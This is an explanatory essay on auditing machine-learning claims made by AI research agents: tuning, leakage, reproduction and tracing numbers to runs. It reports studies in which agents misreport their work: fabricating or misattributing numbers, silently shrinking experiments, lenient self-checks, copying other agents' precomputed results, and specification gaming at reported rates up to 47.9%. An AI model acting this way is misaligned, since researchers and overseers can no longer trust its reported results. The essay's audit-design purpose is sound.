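# Automated Reality Checks for Machine-Learning Claims Made by Research Agents

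## Reality-check studies and the audit that could be built from them

Most machine learning papers report that a new method scores higher than an older one on a shared test. A reality-check study retests a group of these improvements from one field under equal conditions to see how much of the progress is real. Researchers have run such studies in image retrieval, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and several other areas, often years after the original papers came out. They have repeatedly found that much of the reported gain came from something other than the method credited with it. AI systems now make many claims of this form, and the steps of a reality check are regular enough that software could plausibly carry out many of them on each new claim.

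### What a claim of improvement consists of

In an invented example, an AI agent reports that a new training loss lifts an image-retrieval score from 63.0 to 66.0 on one dataset. The figure comes from a single best run, after 50 tuning trials for the new loss and 5 for the old one. Each training run takes 2 H100-hours, where an H100-hour is one hour of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

The method here is the new loss, the formula that measures during training how wrong the model's current output is. The baseline is the existing method it has to beat, an older loss that scored 63.0. The dataset is a collection of labelled photographs, which researchers normally divide into three parts. The researcher trains the model on the training set, chooses between versions of it on the validation set, and uses the test set only for the final measurement. If the test set influences any earlier choice,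 the final score will be too high. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that most papers in its area of image retrieval had no validation set, and that the researchers picked the model with the best test score.

A metric turns a model's output into a number, and the choice of metric can hide differences between models. Recall@1, a common retrieval metric, measures only whether the closest image is of the right kind. A model that returns one correct image followed by nine wrong ones therefore gets the same perfect score as one that returns ten correct images.

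Hyperparameters are settings that somebody has to choose because training does not learn them, such as the size of each learning step. Tuning means trying several configurations and keeping the best, and the tuning budget is the number of tries or the compute used for them. The agent in the invented claim gave its own loss ten times the baseline's budget. That alone could produce a gain, because the best of 50 tries will on average beat the best of 5 even when the two methods are equally good.

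Finally, training involves chance, so two runs of the same configuration give different scores. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 171 results from nine papers on "agent evolution", a family of methods that improve an AI agent by rewriting its prompts, notes or surrounding software without changing the model. The new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 percentage points, about the size of the invented gain, and none of the results included a variance estimate. From their own repeated runs, they calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3.4 points would require about 5 runs per method on the least noisy of four benchmarks and 23 on the noisiest. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so detecting a lead of 1.2 points on the noisiest benchmark would take 181 per method.

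### The three steps of a reality check

Reality-check studies differ in detail, but they draw on the same three steps.

- Rerunning baselines under a common protocol, meaning one fixed set of splits, model sizes, preprocessing, metrics and tuning rules for every method. When Musgrave and colleagues did this for training losses in image retrieval, most of the losses performed about equally well.
- Adding trivial baselines, very simple methods that anything useful ought to beat. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, found that simple older methods, among them nearest-neighbour lookups and linear models, could outperform 11 of 12 neural recommenders.
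- Widening the datasets, to see whether a gain holds outside the place where its authors found it. The twelfth recommender did clearly beat the older methods, but on only one of the datasets in the comparison.

These studies are several years old, but practices seem not to have improved since, at least in graph learning. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compares the baseline scores in published papers with the scores other papers had already recorded for the same methods. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one baseline had a significantly better result on record at the time of publication. The gain over a weak baseline may still be real, since the better score may come from a different split or a larger model. Checking this requires rerunning both methods under one protocol.

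### When the number returns and the claim still fails

Reproduction means running the claimed experiment again to see whether it gives the reported number, while re-evaluation means repeating the comparison under new and fairer conditions. A claim can be wrong even if its number reproduces, although people often treat reproduction as the test of a result.

SkillOpt-Lite is a method that evolves an agent's written instructions. Its developers reported that it raised GPT-5.4 nano's score on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet tasks, by 36.3 points. When Zeng and colleagues reran the method, the best evolved instructions raised the score from 33.5 to 64.6, a gain of 31.1 points, so by the usual standard the large gain had reproduced.

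The researchers then went through the evolved instructions one by one, with an AI agent flagging candidates and a human checking each, and picked the rule that looked most responsible for the gain. It told the agent to write computed values into the answer cells and never formulas. Adding that one sentence to the original, unevolved agent raised its score by 29.0 points, because the grading software read formula cells without recalculating them and so counted every formula as an empty cell. With the grader repaired, the unevolved agent scored 58.0 and the evolved one 64.7, which reduced the gain from 31.1 points to 6.7. Much of the remaining gain may come from the same rule. The repaired grader relies on a spreadsheet program that cannot evaluate some functions, and writing plain values still avoids that problem.

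The score rose by about 30 points, but the agent's skill with spreadsheets did not improve by nearly that much. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Across 27 model-benchmark pairings with reported gains above 3 points, adding a single sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Where the researchers found and fixed a fault in the evaluation, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

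The researchers wrote each rule after reading the evolved instructions, so the test shows that one sentence was enough to produce the gain, but leaves open whether the instructions contained anything else of value. Re-evaluation also confirmed some gains. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair, and the researchers could trace them to better retrieval of supporting articles.

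An experiment can also run without returning its published numbers. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could not obtain the exact published numbers for three of the 12 recommenders in their comparison. They kept all three because by "reproducible" they meant that the available code and data allowed the experiment to run. Usage of the term varies a good deal, so a statement that some share of a field's papers "reproduce" is hard to interpret without knowing which sense its author meant.

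### A track for refutations

Researchers have had trouble finding a venue for reality-check studies. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine-learning conferences should set up a dedicated "Refutations and Critiques" track. Journals can correct a paper or force its retraction. The large conferences, where most of the field prefers to publish, generally have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no procedure for attaching an erratum, and nobody can compel authors to withdraw. Criticism therefore ends up in blog posts and on social media. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher found that a much-discussed new optimiser had beaten a badly tuned baseline, judged that the community would not value a paper saying so, and shared the finding only on Twitter.

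The proposed track would put critiques through peer review, link each accepted one to the paper it criticises and involve the original authors in the process. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately avoided calling it a reproducibility track because results can be reproducible but presented misleadingly. They acknowledge that main conference tracks sometimes accept critical papers, and even give them awards, but say reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticised. They also consider the objections that a special track might attract nit-picking and feuds, and that refutations can themselves be wrong. Critics of one defence against adversarial attacks, for example, found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. The risk of mistaken refutations applies equally to an automated auditor.

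The proposal's sample submission was *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), a critique of a paper that ICLR, one of the main conferences, had selected for an oral presentation in 2025. That paper introduced min-p, a rule for choosing which words a language model may draw from at each step, and reported that it gave better quality and diversity than existing rules. The critics ran min-p and three older rules on a set of school mathematics problems, with many settings for each. They then drew the same number of settings at random for every rule, kept each rule's best score, and repeated the draw 150 times. When compared on equal numbers of settings, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others, though with a second prompt format it came out ahead on 2 of 12 models. In another of the original evaluations, min-p had received about ten times as much tuning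 as the simplest rule, the same ratio as in the invented claim.

Li (2025) took up the idea in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals* after finding errors in the proofs of two published statistics papers. General complaints about method had many outlets. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 191 position papers, including the refutations proposal, and classified 143 of them as arguments for adjusting some existing practice. The refutations proposal addresses a narrower gap, which concerns the re-testing of particular published results.

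### Why the claims of research agents invite routine auditing

A research agent is an AI system that designs and runs experiments and reports a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any system built on a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. In an audit, the agent is the producer of the claim, and the auditor is a separate person or system that re-tests it.

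Volume is one reason to make such audits routine. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 complete papers on AI topics in 417 hours (just over 17 days), at about $1,120 each. Its developers selected 88 experienced volunteers to review the papers, but only 55 submitted any reviews. After three weeks, 26 papers still had no review. Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the other 140, so the output needed checking, but human review had already fallen behind one deployment of one system.

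The other reason is access to code and records. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues started from 26 relevant papers and had to drop 14, after writing to authors for missing code and waiting 30 days for an answer. An agent does all its work on a computer, so whoever runs it can require it to keep everything. The FARS system committed its plans, code, logs and results to a public repository as it went. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had a language model judge whether agents' research contained particular methodological flaws. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code as well.

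Developers do not yet routinely release such records. Of 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A laboratory auditing its own agents can require these records, while a conference or an outside auditor would have to make them a condition of taking the claim seriously.

### The audit, step by step

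An audit of the invented claim would go through five steps, in this order.

1. Fix and reproduce the claim. The auditor writes down exactly what the agent asserts (which loss, which baseline, which dataset and metric, how large a gain), then runs the agent's code to see whether 63.0 and 66.0 come back, and how much they move from one run to the next.
2. Retune the baselines. The old loss gets the same tuning budget as the new one, under a common protocol, which removes the advantage of 50 trials against 5.
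3. Add trivial baselines and null controls. A null control is a run in which the auditor removes or randomises the supposed cause of the gain. Here that could mean putting the old loss back into the agent's otherwise unchanged code. If the score stays near 66.0, something else in the code produced the improvement.
4. Widen the datasets. The auditor repeats the comparison on image collections that the agent did not choose.
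5. Reach a verdict. The auditor states how much of the 3.0 points survived, with what uncertainty, and whether the surviving part supports the claim as the agent worded it.

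## What goes wrong in machine-learning claims made by agents

Whether those five steps are the right ones depends on which mistakes research agents make and how often. Six studies published in 2026 provide evidence on this. They count different things, and some of the models they test are several generations apart, so averaging their rates makes little sense.

### The six studies

Three of the studies looked for defects in finished papers. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each. Scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Most of the problems come from computational science, such as plasma physics and quantum computing, not core machine learning. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*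 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had three agents write computer-science papers, and two of the researchers then reviewed each paper along with its code and logs. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) turned eight prize-winning machine-learning papers into short specifications and had six systems write a paper from each. Human reviewers read the manuscripts that passed automated review, but nobody checked the experiments behind them.

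Two more studies are benchmarks in which an agent starts from a paper's code and has to beat a published score. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, removed the paper's own method and left the older baselines in place. Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026), in *DeltaML-Bench*, asked the agent to improve on the paper's own result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and $3,000 of model use, then had the paper's authors review the agent's work. They did this for two papers and call the method a shadow evaluation.

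| Study | Date (2026) | Systems and models | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | February | GPT-5 in a purpose-built agent | 15 runs on 5 tasks | The original papers' scoring code | 1 run beat the provided baselines |
| Gaddipati and colleagues | May | Six systems, mostly on GPT-4o and o3-mini | 45 manuscripts, of which humans read 10 | Three human reviewers per paper | Fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of evaluations |
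| Zhang and colleagues | May | Codex (GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6), Kimi Code (K2.5) | 117 papers, 39 per agent | Two of the researchers per paper | Paper and files disagreed in 5%, 31% and 77% of papers respectively |
| Moukpe and colleagues | August | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 48 tasks, 2 or 4 runs each | Fixed rules and language models | Gaming in 9.4% to 47.9% of runs with one scaffold, none with the other |
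| Kirgis and colleagues | August | Claude Opus 4.8, with one repeat on GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 research questions | Authors of the unpublished papers | Both papers rejected, no significant gaming found |
| Lee and colleagues | October | Nine agents, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 135 papers | GPT-6 Astra, four times per paper | Integrity defects in 114 papers |

A paper passed only if it satisfied every integrity criterion, about 18 on average. Under this strict rule, 114 of the 135 papers failed and 21 passed. If satisfying 90% of the criteria had been enough, 31 would have passed. Of the 21 that passed, 11 came from GPT-6 Astra, which wrote 15 papers, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. No papers from Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 passed, so a rate measured on one version of a model can be far off for the next.

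GPT-6 Astra came first but was also the judge, so the ranking may reflect favouritism. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It ranked the groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight) in the same order but passed twice as many papers. Favouritism alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the ranking, though 30 papers are too few to be sure. The pass rate clearly depends on which model is judging.

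### Five groups of defects

For the purposes of an audit, it helps to sort the defects by what would expose them.

| Defect | How it could look in the invented claim | Audit step that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or untraceable numbers | No run in the logs scored 66.0 | Reproducing the claim |
| An experiment silently made smaller or different | The code implements only part of the loss that the agent describes | Reproducing the claim, null controls |
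| Unfair comparison | The new loss gets 50 tuning trials and the old one 5 | Retuning the baselines, trivial baselines |
| Leakage or metric misuse | The agent chose its best run by the test score | Common protocol, null controls, new datasets |
| Overstated conclusions | The agent reports a general advance in image retrieval after one run on one dataset | New datasets, verdict |

Leakage means test information reaches the method during training or tuning. These groups of errors overlap somewhat. For example, a baseline score that nobody measured is both an invented number and an unfair comparison.

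### Numbers without a source

In 85 of the 135 papers that Lee and colleagues collected, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, which suggests that agents did not make most of them up. One paper gave a sensor model's score as 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match is a configuration setting.

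An auditor that only searches the files for each reported number would therefore miss most misattributed numbers. In the labelled data, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of them. A number missing from the files was not necessarily invented, since the agent may have computed it and never saved it.

Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi Code sometimes made up experimental results or reported baselines it had never run. Its 77% rate also includes papers where only the settings differed from the code, so it does not measure fabrication alone. Fabricated references appeared in 72% of Kimi Code's papers and 8% of Codex's.

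Reading the manuscript is a poor way to find these problems. CycleResearcher, one of the six systems in MLReplicate, generates text but runs no experiments, so any experimental result it reports as its own is unsupported. Yet human reviewers flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate of the four systems they assessed. The rates for the other three, which did run experiments, were between 59% and 100%. The differences may be noise because there were so few papers, but a low rate from reviewers who never saw the files is weak evidence that the claims are supported.

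### Experiments that shrank or changed

The most common defect reported in *Into the Unknown* was a mismatch between a paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 papers. The judge also found 68 papers in which the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done.

The researchers read the full records of 64 submissions. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two problem sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, but used the launch script's list instead of the original plan, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned runs were missing. The researchers found some form of lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 records. In 21, the agent had reduced the required work without permission, by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier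 comparison.

An auditor can avoid the checker's mistake by listing the runs the claim requires and then looking for each in the logs. The auditor can also use a null control, which removes the component that the paper credits with the gain. If the code never implements that component, the results will not change.

Zhang and colleagues judged about half of their 117 papers underpowered, for example because the agent used a single small dataset, one model size or one random seed where the claim called for more. The rate was 82% for Kimi Code, 41% for Codex and 26% for Claude Code. Codex often labelled its papers as pilot or feasibility studies, which is a fair description of small experiments. It had the fewest mismatches between paper and files, but not the strongest evidence. When Codex repeated the GPU-based projects on faster hardware, its average review score fell slightly.

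### Unfair comparisons, and how little anyone has measured them

In the invented example, both scores could be real, the code could match the description, and the logs could be complete. The claim might then pass most of the integrity checks described so far, because they mainly compare a paper with its own files, and the files from a badly tuned baseline would still agree with the paper.

This is probably why evidence on weak baselines in agents' work is thin. None of the six studies measured how many tuning trials the agents gave their own methods and how many they gave the baselines. What they do offer is indirect:

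- The judge in *Into the Unknown* found misreported baseline results in 15 papers, 12 of them from the three open-weight models. In at least 69 papers the agent did not meet the task's requirements for reproducing the baseline. Both counts concern whether the agent ran and reported the baseline properly, and a baseline can pass on both and still be undertuned.
- Zhang and colleagues noticed that all three of their agents tended to compare against older baselines, even when the related-work section of the same paper mentioned newer ones. They describe this as a shared tendency and give no rate.
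- Garikaparthi and colleagues list, among recurring failures, that agents committed to a method without first replicating the baseline, or changed several things at once so that two results were no longer comparable.

The most direct evidence comes from the two shadow evaluations, though they cover only two papers. In one, an agent was studying how to control the personas of language models. After a critical automated review of its draft, it tested a rival method with an identical training budget, and the paper's main claim no longer held. The human reviewer later said that one of the paper's two approaches was no better than the other once their capacity was matched. According to the automated review of the other paper, it relied on reimplementations that were weaker than the released code.

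DeltaML-Bench has a related weakness. It counts a run as a success if the agent's score is better than the number published in the original paper, but nobody reran the original method with the same tuning effort. GPT-5 succeeded in 49.0% of runs under the best conditions, and it is unclear how many of these successes would remain against an equally tuned baseline.

In the min-p case, human researchers tuned one method about ten times as much as its simplest rival, which is a reason to expect uneven tuning from agents too. How common it is remains a guess.

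### Leakage and misuse of metrics

In 23 of the 135 *Into the Unknown* papers, the agent had used held-out test data during development. Unlike most other defects, this one was spread fairly evenly across agents, with one to four affected papers each, even for the three agents that did best overall. Alfaqeeh and colleagues analyzed the same judgments criterion by criterion and report that papers almost never failed the criteria for test-set leakage. The two teams presumably grouped the criteria differently, so the true rate is uncertain.

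Choosing among runs by their test scores is a milder form of the same problem. The invented claim probably has it, since it reports a single best run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

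Agents can also report a combination of scores that no single model achieved. One ResearchGym task involved searching for images by text and for text by images. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, trained one configuration that scored 79.0% in one direction and another that scored 79.26% in the other, and reported both as results of its method. Each configuration scored 0.1% in the opposite direction. The researchers discarded the result. An auditor who ran one fixed model in both directions would also have caught the problem.

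Even a genuine success can depend on the metric. The GPT-5 agent's only run that beat the provided baselines was on a task about explaining time-series predictions, where the main metric has two variants. The agent scored 0.589 against the baseline's 0.448 on one variant, but did worse than the baseline on the other, with 0.525 against 0.573.

### Conclusions that go too far

The judge in *Into the Unknown* flagged misleading comparisons or conclusions in 21 papers. That is far fewer than the 90 mismatches with code, but a judge can check a number against a log much more easily than it can decide how far a result generalises, so I would not assume the ratio reflects how often each problem occurs. Agents can also overstate negative results. In the second shadow evaluation, the agent tried a handful of internal signals from a model for tabular data, found that none was useful for detecting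 a shift in the data, and concluded that no such signal would be. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

Averages can mislead in a similar way. In DeltaML-Bench, GPT-5 with the better scaffold improved on published results by about 10% on average. But across the eight combinations of model, scaffold and time limit, the five best tasks out of 48 accounted for between 58% and 98% of the total improvement, and in six of the eight the median task showed no improvement. It would be wrong to say that the agent "typically" improves on published work by 10%, even though the average is correct. The audit step of widening the datasets exposes this problem, provided the auditor reports the individual results as well as the mean.

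### Gaming or error

Some defects look deliberate. Specification gaming means meeting a task's stated criterion, usually a score, without doing what the task was for. When Claude Code could not generate the data it needed on ResearchGym, it searched the computer for earlier agents' work and copied their precomputed results into its own folder, stating what it was doing as it went. The researchers call this unambiguous cheating, and they isolated the workspaces before the final runs. Judging by their records, the InnovationEval agents were also aware that they were selecting results.

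Of the six studies, only DeltaML-Bench reports gaming rates. These differ sharply by scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. With a standard scaffold, the checks flagged Claude Sonnet 4 in 33.3% of six-hour runs and 47.9% of twelve-hour runs, and GPT-5 in about 10% of runs at each length. With a scaffold that searches through many candidate solutions, the checks flagged no runs. Moukpe and colleagues built the second scaffold themselves. They did not test which part of it made the difference, or measure how often their checks were wrong.

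That last gap matters because the checks cannot always distinguish gaming from failure. They look for made-up scores written directly into the code, which is hard to do innocently. But they also penalise missing model files and placeholder code, which a crashed or unfinished run would also leave.

Other evidence points towards ordinary error. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' records and code and found no significant gaming. If anything, the agents gave up marketable claims in favour of negative results. In *Into the Unknown*, only 2 of 135 papers presented hard-coded results as computed. Some failures also have no obvious benefit to the agent. On another ResearchGym task, Claude Code kept checking a training log that had stopped updating. It noticed that the timestamp was stuck, attributed this to delayed file writing, and went on waiting for hours after the training had crashed.

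The evidence doesn't show whether misattributed numbers, the largest class of unsupported numbers, come from carelessness or selective reporting. An agent leaves the same trace whether it reads the wrong row of a results file by mistake or picks a more flattering one. The direction of the errors could help separate the two, since careless errors should make the agent's own method look worse about as often as they make it look better. A single claim contains too few errors for this test, but a laboratory that audits hundreds of claims from one agent could run it.

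An auditor can reject a false claim without knowing whether the agent was careless or gaming its score, but the difference affects how far the auditor can trust the agent's records. A careless agent's logs are still useful evidence of what it ran. If the agent was gaming its score, it may have written the logs to match the claim, and the auditor would have to rerun the experiment instead of relying on them.

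## Fixing the claim and reproducing its headline number

Before running anything, the auditor has to decide what would count as reproducing the result. If the auditor decides after seeing the new scores, the decision is easy to bias. A rerun that scores 65.1 could pass as "close to 66" or count as a failure, depending on what the auditor hoped to find.

### Writing down the target

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) fixed such targets for 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, to test whether agents could reproduce them. Before any agent started, the researchers wrote down a configuration, a metric, the reported value, the data it applies to and the result a new run would have to reach for each paper. One target is 79.42% accuracy on the test set of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, with a specified pretrained model. Papers tend to lead with their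 largest experiment, so the researchers looked for the smallest one that still supported the central claim.

For 62 of the 100 papers, a run had to match a reported number. For most of the others, it had to beat a stated baseline or clear a threshold. To decide whether a number matches, RECLAIM uses the paper's own tolerance, or 5% of the reported value if the paper gives none. The 5% default would be too loose for the invented claim, because 5% of 66.0 is 3.3 points, which is more than the whole gain. The new loss could score 63.0, the same as the old one, and still pass.

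Something similar happened in one RECLAIM run. The paper proposed a small change to the normalisation layers of a language model and reported a perplexity of 25.76, against 26.73 for the standard design (lower is better). The agent got 24.93, which was within tolerance, and the auditor marked the result as reproduced. But the agent also trained the standard design and got 25.07, so the advantage shrank from 0.97 to 0.14. Each figure comes from a single run, so the shrinkage may be noise. The auditor noted the narrower gap but still marked the result as reproduced, because the target covered only the new design's perplexity.

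A claim of improvement therefore needs a target for the difference as well as for the score. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu et al., 2026) partly addresses this with ABE-Ralph, a system that guides agents through reproductions and audits the result. Its numerical check requires the new method's score to fall on the same side of the baseline as in the original paper and within a set percentage of the reported score. With a 5% tolerance, though, a score of 63.1 against a baseline of 63.0 would still pass. The size of the gain needs its own tolerance, based on how much scores vary between runs.

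For the invented claim, the target could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The agent's best settings for each loss, with the same network, image size and training length |
| Metric | The agent's retrieval score, from one fixed version of the scoring code |
| Split | The test images of the one dataset, listed by file |
| Reported values | 63.0 and 66.0, a gain of 3.0 |
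| New runs | Three per loss, with random seeds chosen in advance |
| Tolerance | The difference that chance alone could plausibly produce, given the spread between runs |

It also helps to write down what the agent may change if something breaks. Yu and colleagues give the example of a program that runs out of memory. An unconstrained agent might shrink the input images from 256 to 64 pixels a side, which would make the run a different experiment. ABE-Ralph lets the agent process fewer images at a time but keeps their size fixed.

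### What the producer has to hand over

The auditor needs the exact version of the code, the data and how the agent split it, the software environment, and the random seeds. The auditor also needs the model outputs, the scoring code, and the logs of every trial, including the ones that failed.

The best evidence for demanding all this is still the test by Luo and colleagues, in which a language model spotted flaws in agents' research far better with logs and code than from the paper alone. The test covered four failure modes in two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. For each failure mode, half of the 200 projects had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

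| Failure mode | What the agent does | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | Chooses datasets on which high scores are easy | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | Lets test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | Reports the metric that looks best | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | Tries many methods and reports the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% |

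The extra files helped most with leakage, as expected, since the mistake is in the code. Even with them, the model raised a false alarm on 30% of the clean projects, so it was still not reliable. The researchers planted flaws by hand where the agents had produced too few, as with leakage, and real cases may be harder to spot. The detector was a mid-2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A current model would presumably do better with the same files, but it would still struggle with the paper alone because the relevant facts are often missing from it.

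In one experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the agents datasets in which they had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so accuracy on those labels should not be much above 80% or 70%. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or generated its own, and four of those runs reported accuracies above 97%. The finished papers did not always disclose the change of data.

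Leaving out failed trials can change a score. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) found that none of 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the headline score. Most dropped failures without showing a count. They also rescored saved outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing only the reporting rule could move a score by 20.9 percentage points. An auditor who writes a new scoring script may therefore get a different number even when nothing is wrong with the model.

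Even complete logs are unreliable if the agent can change them. In RECLAIM, software outside the agent recorded its commands automatically, but the agent could edit the files afterwards without being detected. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore told their auditor to treat the whole folder as unverified. A laboratory auditing its own agents could instead write the logs to storage that the agents cannot change.

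### Tracing each number to a run

With the files in hand, the auditor looks for the run behind each reported number. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, automated this for papers written by AI. A coding agent first extracts every numerical result and figure label as a separate claim. It then reads the code and logs for contradictions, and runs the experiment only if reading does not settle the matter. Each claim gets one of six verdicts:

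- Verified.
- Data fabrication, where the code uses different data from the data described.
- Experiment fabrication, where the code carries out a different procedure.
- Result fabrication, where the reported number does not match the actual result.
- No code files.
- Insufficient evidence.

"Fabricated" is a strong word for what FabScore labels, since it covers any mismatch, including one caused by an innocent bug. Of 6,978 claims in 144 papers, FabScore verified 50.0%, labelled 21.2% as fabricated and could not settle 28.8%. The fabrication rate ranged from 0.4% in papers by FARS to more than 50% in papers by MLR-Agent, an older system.

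Tracing can catch many fabricated results without new experiments. Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% contradicted a log or results file already in the folder, and only 10.2% were found by rerunning. The order of the steps favours reading, because FabScore runs only what it could not settle by reading. In one FARS paper, the agent reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the difference in its own results file was 2.2.

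Human reviewers confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that FabScore flagged in a sample of 30 papers with Claude Code as its agent, a precision of 98.6%. Nobody measured how many it missed, but with Codex as the agent, FabScore flagged 337 claims in the same papers, and reviewers confirmed 270. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way, Claude Code missed at least 128 real mismatches, nearly half of those known to exist. It may have looked more careful only because it flagged fewer claims.

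For the invented claim, the auditor would find the trial that scored 66.0, compare its settings with the description, and recompute the score from the saved image rankings. RECLAIM's auditor, a language model, can do this kind of recomputation with its own scripts when the logs are inconclusive. The agent's own opinion is a poor substitute for this check. Agents in RECLAIM claimed 128 successful reproductions, and the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overclaimed, with 43 claimed and 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underclaimed, with 19 claimed and 27 confirmed.

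### Comparing the code with the description

A number can come from a real run of the wrong experiment, so the auditor also checks that the code does what the agent describes. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues ran AuditOwl, a system for this kind of check, on 100 randomly chosen papers. An agent compares each paper's claims with its code, and a second pass tries to refute every finding. For the 87 papers with retrievable code, 609 discrepancies survived the second pass, including 388 of high or medium severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 findings from 30 papers and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial.

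Most of the findings are right, but the median paper had seven of them, even though a leading conference had accepted all of these papers. An auditor that rejected every claim with a discrepancy in its code would reject nearly everything, so auditors have to work out which discrepancies could affect the headline number. Missing code is a common obstacle, since AuditOwl found code for every traced result in only 8% of the papers.

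Agents also change experiments without reporting it. Yu and colleagues found such changes in 17 of 30 reproduction runs, several of which had more than one kind.

| Silent change | Example | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early while claiming full validation | The agent tested one of three required configurations | 16 |
| Altering the protocol | A pretrained model failed to download, so the agent trained from scratch | 6 |
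| Replacing the method with something trivial | A text lookup stood in for a text generator | 5 |
| Shrinking the experiment until the conclusion reversed | In small runs, a simple network beat the proposed one | 4 |
| Saving correct numbers under the wrong name | An automatic check then reported an error | 2 |

ABE-Ralph looks for these changes in three ways. It compares the scores, it compares the program's structure with that of the expected method (which would reveal a missing network layer, for example), and it checks whether the code's logic and the logs fit the hypothesis under test. Switching off the score comparison lowered quality by 0.7 points on the researchers' own 100-point scale, switching off the structural check lowered it by 1.6, and switching off the logic check lowered it by 5.5. I would not read much into the exact figures, because the scale is the researchers' own and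 also includes points for things like a tidy repository. The order is plausible, though, because a lookup table can produce a believable score.

Missed discrepancies seem to be a bigger weakness than false alarms. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a set of Stanford slides from 2026, reports that the top model found only 46.7% of the 92 real mismatches between papers and code in the SciCoQA benchmark. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute low recall partly to using a single agent, which has limited room for a long paper and its code and tends to look for discrepancies from one side only. Their multi-agent system improved recall and precision by up to 22.8%. Adding agents also raised more false alarms at first, so the researchers had to add a negotiation step and a filter to reduce them.

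For the invented claim, this check would focus on the loss. The auditor could calculate the loss by hand for a few images and see whether the code returns the same values.

### Running it again

If the agent saved the trained model behind the invented claim, the auditor can score it on the test images and should get almost exactly 66.0. This easy check confirms only the measurement. To find out whether training with the new loss reliably produces such a model, the auditor has to train again.

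RECLAIM gives a sense of how well agents perform on their own. Salunkhe and colleagues ran four agents once on each paper and sorted the papers by what their authors had released.

| Released by the authors | Best agent | All four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% reproduced | 23% |
| Code and data | 27% | 22% |
| No code | 15% | 10% |

These rates probably understate what an auditor could achieve today. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost. They also withheld the exact configuration, so the agents had to work it out from the paper. An auditor with the producer's full records would start with much more information. Even so, the best agent failed on most of the papers for which everything was available.

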